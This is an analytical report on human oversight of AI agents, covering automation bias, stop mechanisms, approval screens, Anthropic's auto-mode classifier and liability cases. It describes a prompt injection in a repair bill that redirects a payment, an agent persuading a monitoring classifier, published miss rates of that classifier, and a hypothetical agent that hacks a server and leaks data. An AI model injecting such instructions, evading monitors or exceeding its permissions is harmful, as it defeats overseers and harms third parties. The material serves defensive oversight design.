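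The second claim is that requiring a person to check each match gives senior officials someone else to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible, since they had chosen to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

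Green also finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's judgment in *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed a judge to consider a risk score when sentencing a defendant, partly because the sentence would have been the same without it. Green argues that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify using it.

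As an alternative, Green proposes oversight of institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any planned human review works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) concluded more narrowly that organisations should rely on human monitors only where there is evidence that the monitors prevent harm in the case at hand.

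Green's evidence is arguably more mixed than his conclusion. He cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of an algorithm's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also found gains where people were better at the task than the AI. These results do not show that human review is a safeguard in general, but they are a reason to keep it where reviewers have knowledge the system lacks. Walter's test could accommodate both findings.

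Review also has purposes other than correcting errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. Green's evidence on accuracy does not address these purposes, though his point about scapegoats challenges the claim about accountability.

People can also intervene before an individual decision is made. TechDispatch (2025), a European data protection briefing, discusses integrating human judgement at various stages, including design and real-time monitoring. This is compatible with Green's proposal, because he criticises human judgement at the point of a specific decision. But his proposal also needs testing, because members of the public who review an agency's written case for an algorithm may defer to its technical claims, much as caseworkers defer to a score.

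### Automation bias in the AI Act

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, and they ask whether that awareness is enough, who has to ensure it, and how anyone could prove a breach.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual does not fulfil the provider's duty, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They say providers should have to take measures that reduce automation bias. The research supports them. Green cites evidence that the bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who were directly warned about discrimination were still no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one.

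Warnings could also make reviewers distrust recommendations too much. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers may encourage this overcorrection because Article 14 names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. The omission may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as people keep control. But in the insurer's case, reviewers who became quicker to overturn recommendations without judging them any better would leave 371 wrong decisions instead of 175.

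The duty also falls on providers, who control only some of the causes of automation bias. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many files each reviewer gets. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty as part of their obligations under Article 26. A court could accept this, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

It is even harder to prove that a reviewer deferred to the machine. A single wrong approval is not enough, since she might have made the same mistake alone. Experiments could show whether a process is prone to this bias, but rerunning one for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of reviewers' decisions. They suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state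 of research. They also mention testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but think legislators would probably find it too costly to require everywhere.

The Act exempts certain systems in sensitive fields from these duties if their provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for example because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Reviewers may still rely too heavily on such a system, but no authority checks the provider's judgement in advance.

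### Comparing the remedies

The insurer could ask reviewers to reach a preliminary decision before they see the assistant's recommendation. Green, who doubts most forms of review, considers this promising and cites two studies, one of which he co-wrote, in which such prompts improved results. A typical file takes 12 minutes to read, so doing this for every file would take 720 hours a month, and the reviewers have 480. Doing it for a random 5 per cent would take 36 hours. That would not directly improve the other decisions, but comparing the reviewers' preliminary decisions with the assistant's recommendations would help the insurer estimate how often the assistant is wrong.

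Displaying the assistant's uncertainty takes less effort but has weaker support. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference on average. The experiments varied, so a good display may still help in some settings. Explanations can also do harm by increasing people's trust in incorrect recommendations, as they did in studies Green cites.

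Planted test cases mainly serve to measure human review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes "habituation testing", in which reviewers receive harmless but materially incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they can take effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of reviews. The paper does not report a trial of this method, so it is not evidence that reviewers become more careful when they know some cases are tests.

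If the insurer planted 60 wrong recommendations a month and the reviewers caught 36, it could estimate their catch rate at 60 per cent, give or take about 12 percentage points. For one reviewer with 20 test cases, the margin would be about 21 points, which is too wide to justify rewarding or disciplining anyone. The insurer would also need to include recommendations it knows are correct, because otherwise reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

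One argument for fewer reviews is that the testers' attention declined after 50 prompts. Claude Code's users also reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although plans may give them more to disagree with. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. These experiments showed an average gain of 0.22, which was not statistically significant.

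An automated filter can choose what people review, but it also stops safe actions and misses dangerous ones. In Anthropic's tests of an early version of auto mode, a fast first stage wrongly stopped 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real actions. Adding a slower second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The test had only 52 dangerous actions, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic does not consider auto mode a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

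The insurer wants a person to decide every refusal, so it can only remove other files from the reviewers' queue. Suppose it removes 1,200 files in which the assistant recommends payment, and these contain 20 of the 180 errors. The reviewers then have 12 minutes for each of the remaining 2,400, enough to read a typical file. Even if they still catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturn 3 per cent of correct recommendations, the number of wrong decisions falls from 175 to about 151, because they review fewer correct recommendations. But if the removed files contain errors at the same 5 per cent rate as the rest, the number is about 176, and any improvement depends on reviewers using the extra time to make better decisions. The insurer should therefore keep sending reviewers a random sample of the removed files to check that errors in them are rare.

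## Where the three requirements depend on each other or conflict

The insurer's three reviewers decide the refusals and also take over the claims assistant's work if it stops. A stop that protects claimants from wrong payments can therefore leave the reviewers less time for refusals, even if the insurer was handling them properly.

### When stopping does harm

Some systems cannot be switched off safely because people depend on them from minute to minute. A hypothetical card-payment service uses a model to block fraud. It handles 10,000 payments an hour, of which 20 are fraudulent and average $200 each. When the model fails, one response the company considers is a limit of $100 per payment, which would block a tenth of the honest payments and 15 of the 20 fraudulent ones. The five that still got through would average $60.

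| Response | Honest payments refused per hour | Fraud let through per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Halt all payments | 9,980 | $0 |
| Continue without the model | 0 | $4,000 |
| Continue with a $100 limit | About 1,000 | $300 |

Halting prevents $4,000 of fraud but leaves almost 10,000 customers unable to pay, some of them at a pharmacy or a petrol station. The limit is probably the best choice for an hour or two. It will become less effective as fraudsters notice it and split their payments. The company should therefore also cap the number of payments per card and decide in advance when to end the restricted service.

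Suppose a hospital uses a model to monitor patients' readings and alert nurses when someone seems to be deteriorating. If the model stops, the nurses may not notice, because they also receive no alerts on a quiet night. The hospital therefore needs a separate signal that the model is off, and a cruder fallback, such as fixed alarm limits for heart rate and oxygen. If the fixed limits set off 40 alarms a day instead of six, and each takes ten minutes to check, the nurses will spend almost seven hours a day on alarms instead of one.

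Whether to leave a faulty alert model running beside the fallback depends on the fault. If the model misses some patients, it can still help with the others, as long as nobody assumes that a patient without an alert is fine. It does more harm if it raises hundreds of false alerts, because these take up the nurses' time.

Designers can reduce the harm of stopping an agent by stopping it less often. When the automated check in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. The software stops the agent and calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, it ends the process. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the whole task.

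Continuing in a degraded form can also be dangerous. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) recounts the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could not work and the aircraft switched to a mode that gave the pilots primary control without the usual protection against stalls. With several alarms sounding, one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing the stall, then announced it again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

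The aircraft lost a protection when its crew most needed it. The insurer could make a similar mistake if its software checked account numbers against claimants' records only when the assistant made the payment. Staff who pay claims by hand during an outage will be in a hurry and need that check at least as much.

Human intervention can also defeat a safeguard that is working. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, backup pumps started automatically. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a key tank. Misled by their instruments, the operators thought too much water was flowing and shut the pumps off. More than a third of the core melted. The principles call for people to be able to override a system, but they seldom distinguish between halting it and removing its limits. The insurer could let any reviewer halt payments alone, but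 require two managers to approve raising the $500 limit or switching off a check.

### When the fallback overloads the reviewers

If the claims assistant were off for a month and the three reviewers had to handle all 10,000 claims, their 480 hours would allow 2.9 minutes per claim instead of eight. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer could read about 720 words in that time, a quarter of a typical refused claim. Giving every claim the full 12 minutes would take 2,000 hours, the work of twelve and a half reviewers. Many routine claims are shorter, but the insurer would still need far more than three reviewers.

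This would also harm the people whose claims the assistant proposed to refuse. Their files already get less time than they need, and a refusal after less than three minutes may not count as meaningful human involvement. A forged bill is also more likely to be accepted when nobody reads most of the file, so an attacker might gain from provoking a stop.

The simplest remedy is to keep two queues. The reviewers continue with their usual files at eight minutes each, while the claims the assistant would have paid are held until it is repaired. A one-day stop leaves 320 claims waiting, which the repaired assistant can process without help. But if the insurer has limited the assistant to 50 payments an hour, as in the earlier example, and 40 new claims arrive every hour, clearing the queue takes 32 working hours, or four days. Raising the limit would speed this up but weaken a protection just after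 a fault.

Making claimants wait becomes harder to justify the longer a stop lasts, since someone who can wait a day for a car repair may lose work after a fortnight. The reviewers could take only urgent claims from the second queue. If one in ten were urgent, they would have 4,240 files in the month and 6.8 minutes for each. The insurer could also pay the smallest bills under a fixed rule and check a sample later, accepting that some payments will be wrong.

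Reviewers also need practice. Elish cites research showing that people's skills decline when automation takes over their work. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, which pilots monitor more than they fly. Reviewers who see only doubtful claims and proposed refusals may likewise be slow at assessing ordinary ones. Assessing 20 ordinary claims a month without the assistant would take each reviewer about four hours, and the insurer would learn how fast its fallback is.

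### What an approval request should show

Human approval protects against prompt injection only if the attacker cannot control what the reviewer reads. Suppose an assistant proposes to pay a $4,500 repair bill, which exceeds its limit and needs a reviewer's approval. If the assistant writes the approval request, the reviewer is relying on the system she is supposed to check. An injected instruction that changed the payment could also have changed the description. Even without an attacker, the assistant may describe its action incorrectly.

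The payment system should therefore build the request from the instruction it has received and will carry out if she agrees.

| Built from | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| The assistant's description | Payment for rear bumper repair, in line with the policy |
| The payment instruction and the insurer's records | $4,500 to an account that differs from the one on the claimant's record |

Her approval should cover only that instruction. If the amount or the account changes afterwards, the approval lapses. The payment system should also carry out the stored instruction directly, because the instruction could change if the assistant had to send it again.

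Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the classifier that checks actions in Claude Code. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but the software removes the agent's comments and tool results. Otherwise the agent could give a persuasive excuse, such as that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. When Anthropic left this material in, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The classifier also has to assess an action by its effects instead of its wording. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier examines the program, and it treats a chain of commands as one action.

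These tests concerned a model as approver, but a person can be persuaded too. A person who sees only the proposed action also cannot tell where its details came from, just as Anthropic's classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it invented. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* recommends that a request show both the proposed action and the information the agent used. The insurer could put the original bill beside the payment details and show the assistant's summary last, labelled as the assistant's. For changes to a supplier's bank details, ITPro suggests a separate check outside the agent's control. The insurer could phone the claimant on the number it already holds.

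People may approve a dangerous action even when the request shows it accurately. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the approval prompt displayed the dangerous command itself, and most testers approved it. A payment is easier to review because its important details fit on a few lines. A 200-line program can be condensed that much only if a person or model describes it, and in that case restricting what the program can access is safer than relying on a person's approval.

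### Letting a second model approve

Because people approve so many actions without looking closely, some companies now let a second model approve routine ones. In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, the agent can always read and search files. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those changes. Everything else goes to the second model, a classifier with more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security and bypassing review.

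The case for auto mode is strongest when the alternative is careless review or no review. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and that 62 per cent of users have worked that way or told the tool to stop asking permission for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Auto mode's check misses one dangerous action in six, but it is still a clear improvement for these users.

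The published error rates vary with the test:

| Test of auto mode | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also given to human testers | 11% missed |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7% missed, down from 12% before improvements |
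| 720 prompt injection attempts on each of three Claude models, by Trajectory Labs | None succeeded |

Anthropic ran or arranged all of these tests, the first three on the early version. Auto mode contributed little to the result in the last row. Without auto mode, 0.09 per cent of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded, or two out of 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks to an older Claude model. By contrast, the equivalent mode in OpenAI's Codex cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

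In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up some work, and the agent overwrites the history that colleagues share. The classifier detects the overwriting but treats the vague request as permission for it. This weakness is a problem in an approver, whose main job is to establish what someone has permitted.

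Even a perfect classifier would not satisfy a legal requirement that a person make the decision. The test under Article 22 of the GDPR and the British Act is whether a person took part, regardless of the error rate. If one model proposes refusing a loan and another approves the refusal, the decision is still solely automated. Switching on auto mode does not change this, and neither does handing the session to a person after repeated blocks, because nobody reviews what the classifier allowed.

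The insurer could still use a second model to approve payments that give claimants everything they asked for, and send refusals and smaller payments to its reviewers. High-impact actions would still need a person's approval, as the six cyber agencies and Anthropic both advise. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans the following week. The published safety data for auto mode all come from Claude Code, so they are less reliable for predicting how it will perform in other kinds of work.

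### Who answers when several things go wrong

Suppose an intruder in a garage's billing software adds a line to a $4,500 repair bill with instructions to pay a different account. A recent update has broken the insurer's check that account numbers match. The claim is large enough to go to a reviewer, but her screen shows only the assistant's summary. She approves it in 40 seconds, and the intruder gets the money. Preventing the attack, the malfunction or the careless approval would have prevented the loss.

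The claimant is still waiting for her money and will want it from the insurer. The best-known ruling on a similar question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full fare, applied and received no refund.

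Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

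The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which required it to conclude that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This is narrower than the reading in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), which takes the ruling to establish that companies are liable for what their AI systems say on their behalf. An airline with good test records might have had a defence, but Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A small-claims decision also does not bind other courts.

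Still, the reasoning makes it hard for the insurer to tell its claimant to seek payment from the model's provider or the garage instead. It owes her the money under the policy in any case. How the insurer then shares the loss with the others is a separate dispute, and the law on it is less settled.

Contracts will partly settle who bears the loss. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term may leave the insurer with the whole loss even if the provider's update caused the fault. It does not ordinarily bind the claimant, because contracts generally bind only the parties to them, as IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) explains.

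IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, wrote the paper after discussions with more than 20 members of the legal community. Most of them thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. They also expected victims to struggle to prove who was at fault, because several companies each control part of an agent and the relevant facts may be secret or expensive to obtain. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would relieve victims of that burden, but the group worried that it could make liability open-ended and encourage others to take less care.

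Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that agents act too fast, and through too many parties, for existing law to establish who is responsible. This seems exaggerated for a customer with a contract, since Moffatt won without a lawyer. It is more convincing for third parties who have no contract. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* retells an example from the IMDA paper in which an agent has to book a class for its user at midnight. The server with her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. The company that built the model does not know of the server's owner, and nobody told the agent to hack the server.

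Later American rulings differ. In August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, considered Perplexity's shopping agent, which Amazon wanted to keep off its website. The court held that, under the federal hacking law, the user was accessing Amazon's computers, not Perplexity. It described the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by the law firm ZwillGen. Like the Canadian tribunal, the court declined to treat software as responsible for an act, but it attributed the access to the user instead of the company that supplied the agent.

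The result depended on how the product worked. Perplexity's servers sent instructions to a browser on the user's computer and never communicated directly with Amazon's servers, according to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. The result might differ for an agent that runs on its provider's servers. The court also left other claims open, including tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence), according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court let the ruling stand in September.

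In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, a federal court in California allowed job applicants to pursue the theory that the supplier of screening software can be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*. Both rulings are preliminary, and neither involved an injected instruction or a person who approved the action. Dickinson Wright also describes a Senate bill, announced on 1 October 2026, that could make both an agent's builder and the business running it liable when the agent hacks something.

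None of this protects the reviewer from blame inside the company. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

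Elish's examples include the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was disabled in self-driving mode. Elish writes about public blame more than legal liability, and she does not claim that operators are blameless. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, where plaintiffs and newspapers blamed the manufacturer. Those accidents had come to light slowly, and the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned.

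The insurer's reviewer is more like the safety driver, because her name is on the approval. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, offers a better rule in ITPro's article: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In her view, an employee is responsible for the decision she can actually make. The reviewer is responsible for spending only 40 seconds if her workload allowed more. But more time with the same summary would not have revealed the wrong account.

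| What went wrong | Who controlled it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The planted line | The intruder; the garage, for its own security | The original bill and how it arrived |
| The broken comparison | Whoever wrote, tested and installed the update | Test results and the date of the change |
| The incomplete screen | The managers who approved its design | A copy of the screen as the reviewer saw it |
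| The quick approval | The reviewer, as far as she had time and information | Her workload that day and the documents she opened |

Most of this evidence disappears unless the insurer decides beforehand to save it. If the log records only a name and a time, the reviewer will look like the cause.

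## How organisations put the requirements into practice

Unlike the insurer, which has only one system, an organisation with hundreds needs a standard procedure, because it cannot decide separately for each one what to test and which records to keep. These procedures are easier to compare if the same questions are asked of each: who owns a system, what the organisation reviews before release, which actions need a person's approval, who can stop the system, and what evidence the organisation publishes.

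The answers also differ in how strong they are as evidence. A policy allowing reviewers to stop payments is only a promise. An installed switch shows that the insurer has built the control, but only a recorded test shows that the switch works.

### Owners and reviews before release

Microsoft rewrote the Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for AI, over the past year, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). One chapter covers the systems Microsoft develops, and a new one covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys for its staff or customers. Some requirements apply to every system, and others apply only in certain scenarios, such as agents or the most capable models. Microsoft can therefore add rules for a new kind of product without rewriting the whole Standard.

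Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer co-lead the council that oversees the programme. The council's members are senior executives from every part of the business. Leaders in each division and "champions" in the product teams put policy changes into practice. When a team deploys another company's application, it has to record any significant risk that remains and its reasons for going ahead, which gives a later investigator more information than a signature alone.

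Before a release, Microsoft employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an automatic process assigns the requirements that apply. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews, which are for systems that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A model that decides loan applications would qualify. More than 30 per cent of the Sensitive Use cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems. In one summary, Microsoft applies this figure to the 2,500 product reviews instead, so it is unclear how many of those reviews involved agents.

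Microsoft's totals mainly measure effort. They amount to about ten product reviews every working day, but Microsoft does not report how many products its reviewers rejected, delayed or changed, so a process that approved everything could produce the same totals. The case studies are more informative. While testing an image generator, MAI-Image-1, a team found that a request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce pictures of children, although the request did not mention children. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

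Allianz, a German insurer active in almost 70 countries, starts with a register of its AI uses. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, staff register every use early and assess its risks at each stage until they retire it. Allianz (2026) counts more than 900 registered uses. A register is a modest control, but a company needs to know which AI systems it has before it can stop one.

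The Australian government puts more emphasis on individual responsibility. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, published in June 2026, tells federal agencies how to build and run agents. Its first criterion requires agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent reaches them over many steps on its own. A separate policy requires each agency to have accountable officials and publish a statement about its use of AI. In the Digital Transformation Agency's own statement, which appears in ANU School of Cybernetics' *Digital Transformation Agency*, these officials are the AI branch manager and the chief operating officer. They hold the role for the whole agency, so an agency with several agents still has to decide who is accountable for each one.

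Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents that customers adapt, so the companies and their customers share responsibility for them. Both companies test their models before release and publish results in system cards, but the customer chooses much of the data, the tools and the permissions. An insurer that connects such an agent to its payment system therefore needs its own review and someone of its own who is responsible for the agent.

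### Copilot Cowork, from review to release

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and carries out other tasks in a user's Microsoft 365 account. Because it acts on the user's behalf, it went through a Sensitive Use review. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified four main risks: jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, harmful content, and inaccurate or unreliable work.

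The developers then tested Cowork against these risks. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no attack rates or baseline for comparison, so a customer cannot use this result to decide whether Cowork is safe enough to read email from strangers.

Cowork asks for approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original request. This exception makes the product less irritating, but it requires a judgement about what the request permitted. If a user writes "sort out Thursday's supplier meeting", it is unclear whether Cowork may cancel the meeting. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its auto mode came from treating a vague request as permission. Microsoft does not explain whether Cowork's own model or separate software makes this judgement. The six cyber agencies advise against leaving the judgement to the agent.

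Cowork also works within the user's existing permissions, so it cannot open files that the user cannot open. This is weaker than least privilege. If a finance director asks it to arrange a lunch, it may be able to open the payroll files, because the director can.

Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. A gradual release limits how many people a fault can affect and lets developers observe uses they did not think to test. Microsoft does not report which problems it found in those months.

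### Which actions wait for a person

Anthropic lets users choose, for each action, whether Claude can always take it, must ask first, or cannot take it. For example, a user might let Claude read their calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Blocking an action is the safest choice because it does not depend on anyone reading an approval request carefully.

To reduce approval fatigue on long tasks, Claude Code's Plan Mode has the agent present its whole plan, which the user can edit and approve before the agent acts. The user can consider the plan as a whole instead of hurriedly approving each action, but must decide before the agent has met any unexpected problems. Agents can also pass parts of a task to other copies of Claude that work in parallel, so the user no longer sees a single sequence of actions. Anthropic is still exploring how to keep such work understandable.

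To help Claude handle surprises, Anthropic trains it to pause when it is unsure. The company constructs ambiguous situations and reinforces Claude's choice to ask instead of assume. For instance, if an expenses system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a limit, Claude might ask whether to check the expenses policy before trying again.

On complex tasks, Claude checks in with the user about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the training had an effect. But Anthropic does not compare Claude with a model that lacked the training, and the rate does not show whether Claude paused at the right moments, since a model that is confidently wrong will not pause.

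OpenAI's business customers can build workspace agents, which work with a company's connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that write or change something need a person's approval by default, but the agent's author can change this setting. The author may also be the person who would benefit most from fewer approval requests. Administrators can set firmer limits by restricting which apps and actions are available, and the permissions in the connected systems still apply.

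ChatGPT's agent mode, which is also meant for individual users, asks for confirmation before high-impact actions. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* also mentions monitoring for prompt injection and a watch mode, in which the user has to supervise the agent on certain websites. At its launch, the agent needed active supervision to send an email and refused bank transfers, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*. OpenAI warns that these safeguards do not eliminate all risks. This information may be out of date, because the software vendor Spur reports that ChatGPT Work replaced agent mode on 9 July 2026 and that it still asks before making a booking or payment.

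The Australian addendum is stricter about the ability to intervene than about advance approval. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, agencies *must* have effective human oversight, including a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. They *should*, but are not required to, keep approvals for high-impact tools and prevent agents from bypassing them. The addendum also allows agents to run by themselves while people watch and step in when needed.

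Western Australia has a simpler and stricter rule. Its *ADR 011* prohibits AI tools from taking high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions without prior human approval. If a state agency ran the claims assistant, this rule could forbid all 6,400 of its automatic payments, since a bank payment is hard to reverse. At eight minutes each, approving them would take about 853 hours a month, and the three reviewers already use all 480 of their available hours. A federal agency might let the payments continue under supervision, but it would need a waiting period so that a supervisor could intervene before the money was sent.

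### Food spoilage claims at Allianz

Project Nemo, which Allianz introduced in Australia in July 2025, closely resembles the constructed example. It handles claims of less than 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils during a power cut. Storms produce thousands of these claims just when staff are busy with more serious damage.

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer who loses A$250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut. A planning agent starts the work, and another monitors data security. Three more check whether her policy covers the loss, whether weather records match her claim, and whether there are signs of fraud. A sixth works out the payment. The last agent reviews the process and writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The file reaches this final review within five minutes of her submitting the claim.

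The employee has the authority to decide, but the article does not mention whether she sees the original evidence as well as the summary. If the weather agent checked the wrong town, a summary stating that the weather matched would not help her notice the mistake. The auditing agent might catch it, but only by checking the weather records itself instead of accepting the first agent's answer.

Allianz has described the human role in claims decisions in two ways. In November 2025, Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, said, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." In March 2026, Allianz wrote that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, but did not mention approvals. The later account may just be shorter, or Allianz may have begun to pay some claims automatically. Such a change would hardly matter to a customer with a valid claim, but it would matter to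 an auditor, because a person would then see only selected cases instead of making every decision.

In Germany, Allianz processed 49.7 per cent of its pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. Janssen called "human-in-the-loop" a core principle across all the company's AI applications. These statements are compatible only because Allianz uses the phrase broadly, to mean that designated people monitor a system and can intervene or correct its results. Experts handle cases where the system is uncertain, and customers can always reach a person. Allianz does not state whether any of the automated decisions refuse a claim or reduce a payment.

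The results Allianz publishes are mostly about speed. The time to process a small spoilage claim in Australia fell from about seven days to less than one. Allianz also trains employees to challenge the AI's recommendations and has dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with the actual outcomes of claims. It therefore presumably knows its error rate, but it does not publish that rate or how often employees overrule the system. Similarly, Microsoft reports that its human resources advisers review every answer Copilot drafts and handle 20 per cent more cases than before, but it does not report how many wrong drafts they caught.

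### Who can stop the system

Microsoft's tools give each agent its own identity, which an administrator can block or revoke. Administrators can also define which tools an agent may use under which conditions, and require approval for sensitive or irreversible actions.

For problems that need more than a switch, Microsoft wrote incident playbooks on 13 topics in 2025. The playbooks set out a common process for security, product and legal staff, who practise it in drills. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions that year, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft does not publish how long it took to contain these cases, which would be a better measure of the playbooks than how many there are.

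The addendum from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists what agencies must design: automatic rollback, redundant checks, alerts, and kill switches that halt an agent at once. Each agency has to set minimum technical requirements for its kill switches and connect them to its operations. The addendum does not set a time limit, so one agency might require a halt within a minute and another within an hour. Its legal weight is also unclear, because it uses the word "must" but is presented as best practice guidance.

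When an agency retires an agent, it must shut down the agent's processes and deal with its memory, tools and logs. The Digital Transformation Agency allows agencies to remove or repurpose the logs. Agencies should keep a copy first, because someone may still challenge a decision the agent made.

The user is usually the one who stops a consumer agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, users can interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop a task at any point. This works when someone is watching the screen, but many business agents start automatically when an email arrives or a record changes, and there may be nobody there to stop them.

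### What outsiders have been able to check

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) compares the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It records 45 facts about each agent, such as how users approve actions and whether anyone outside the company had tested it. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries but commented substantively on only four.

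Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could work autonomously did not. These were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the operator can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An insurer on such a platform might hesitate to stop a faulty claims agent if this also shut down its customer service.

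Approval requirements also had gaps. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it. The AI Agent Index entry *ChatGPT Agent* records that OpenAI's agent could sometimes carry on if the user did not answer its question. That may be harmless when the question is about a report's layout, but when an agent needs approval to act, it has to treat no answer as a refusal.

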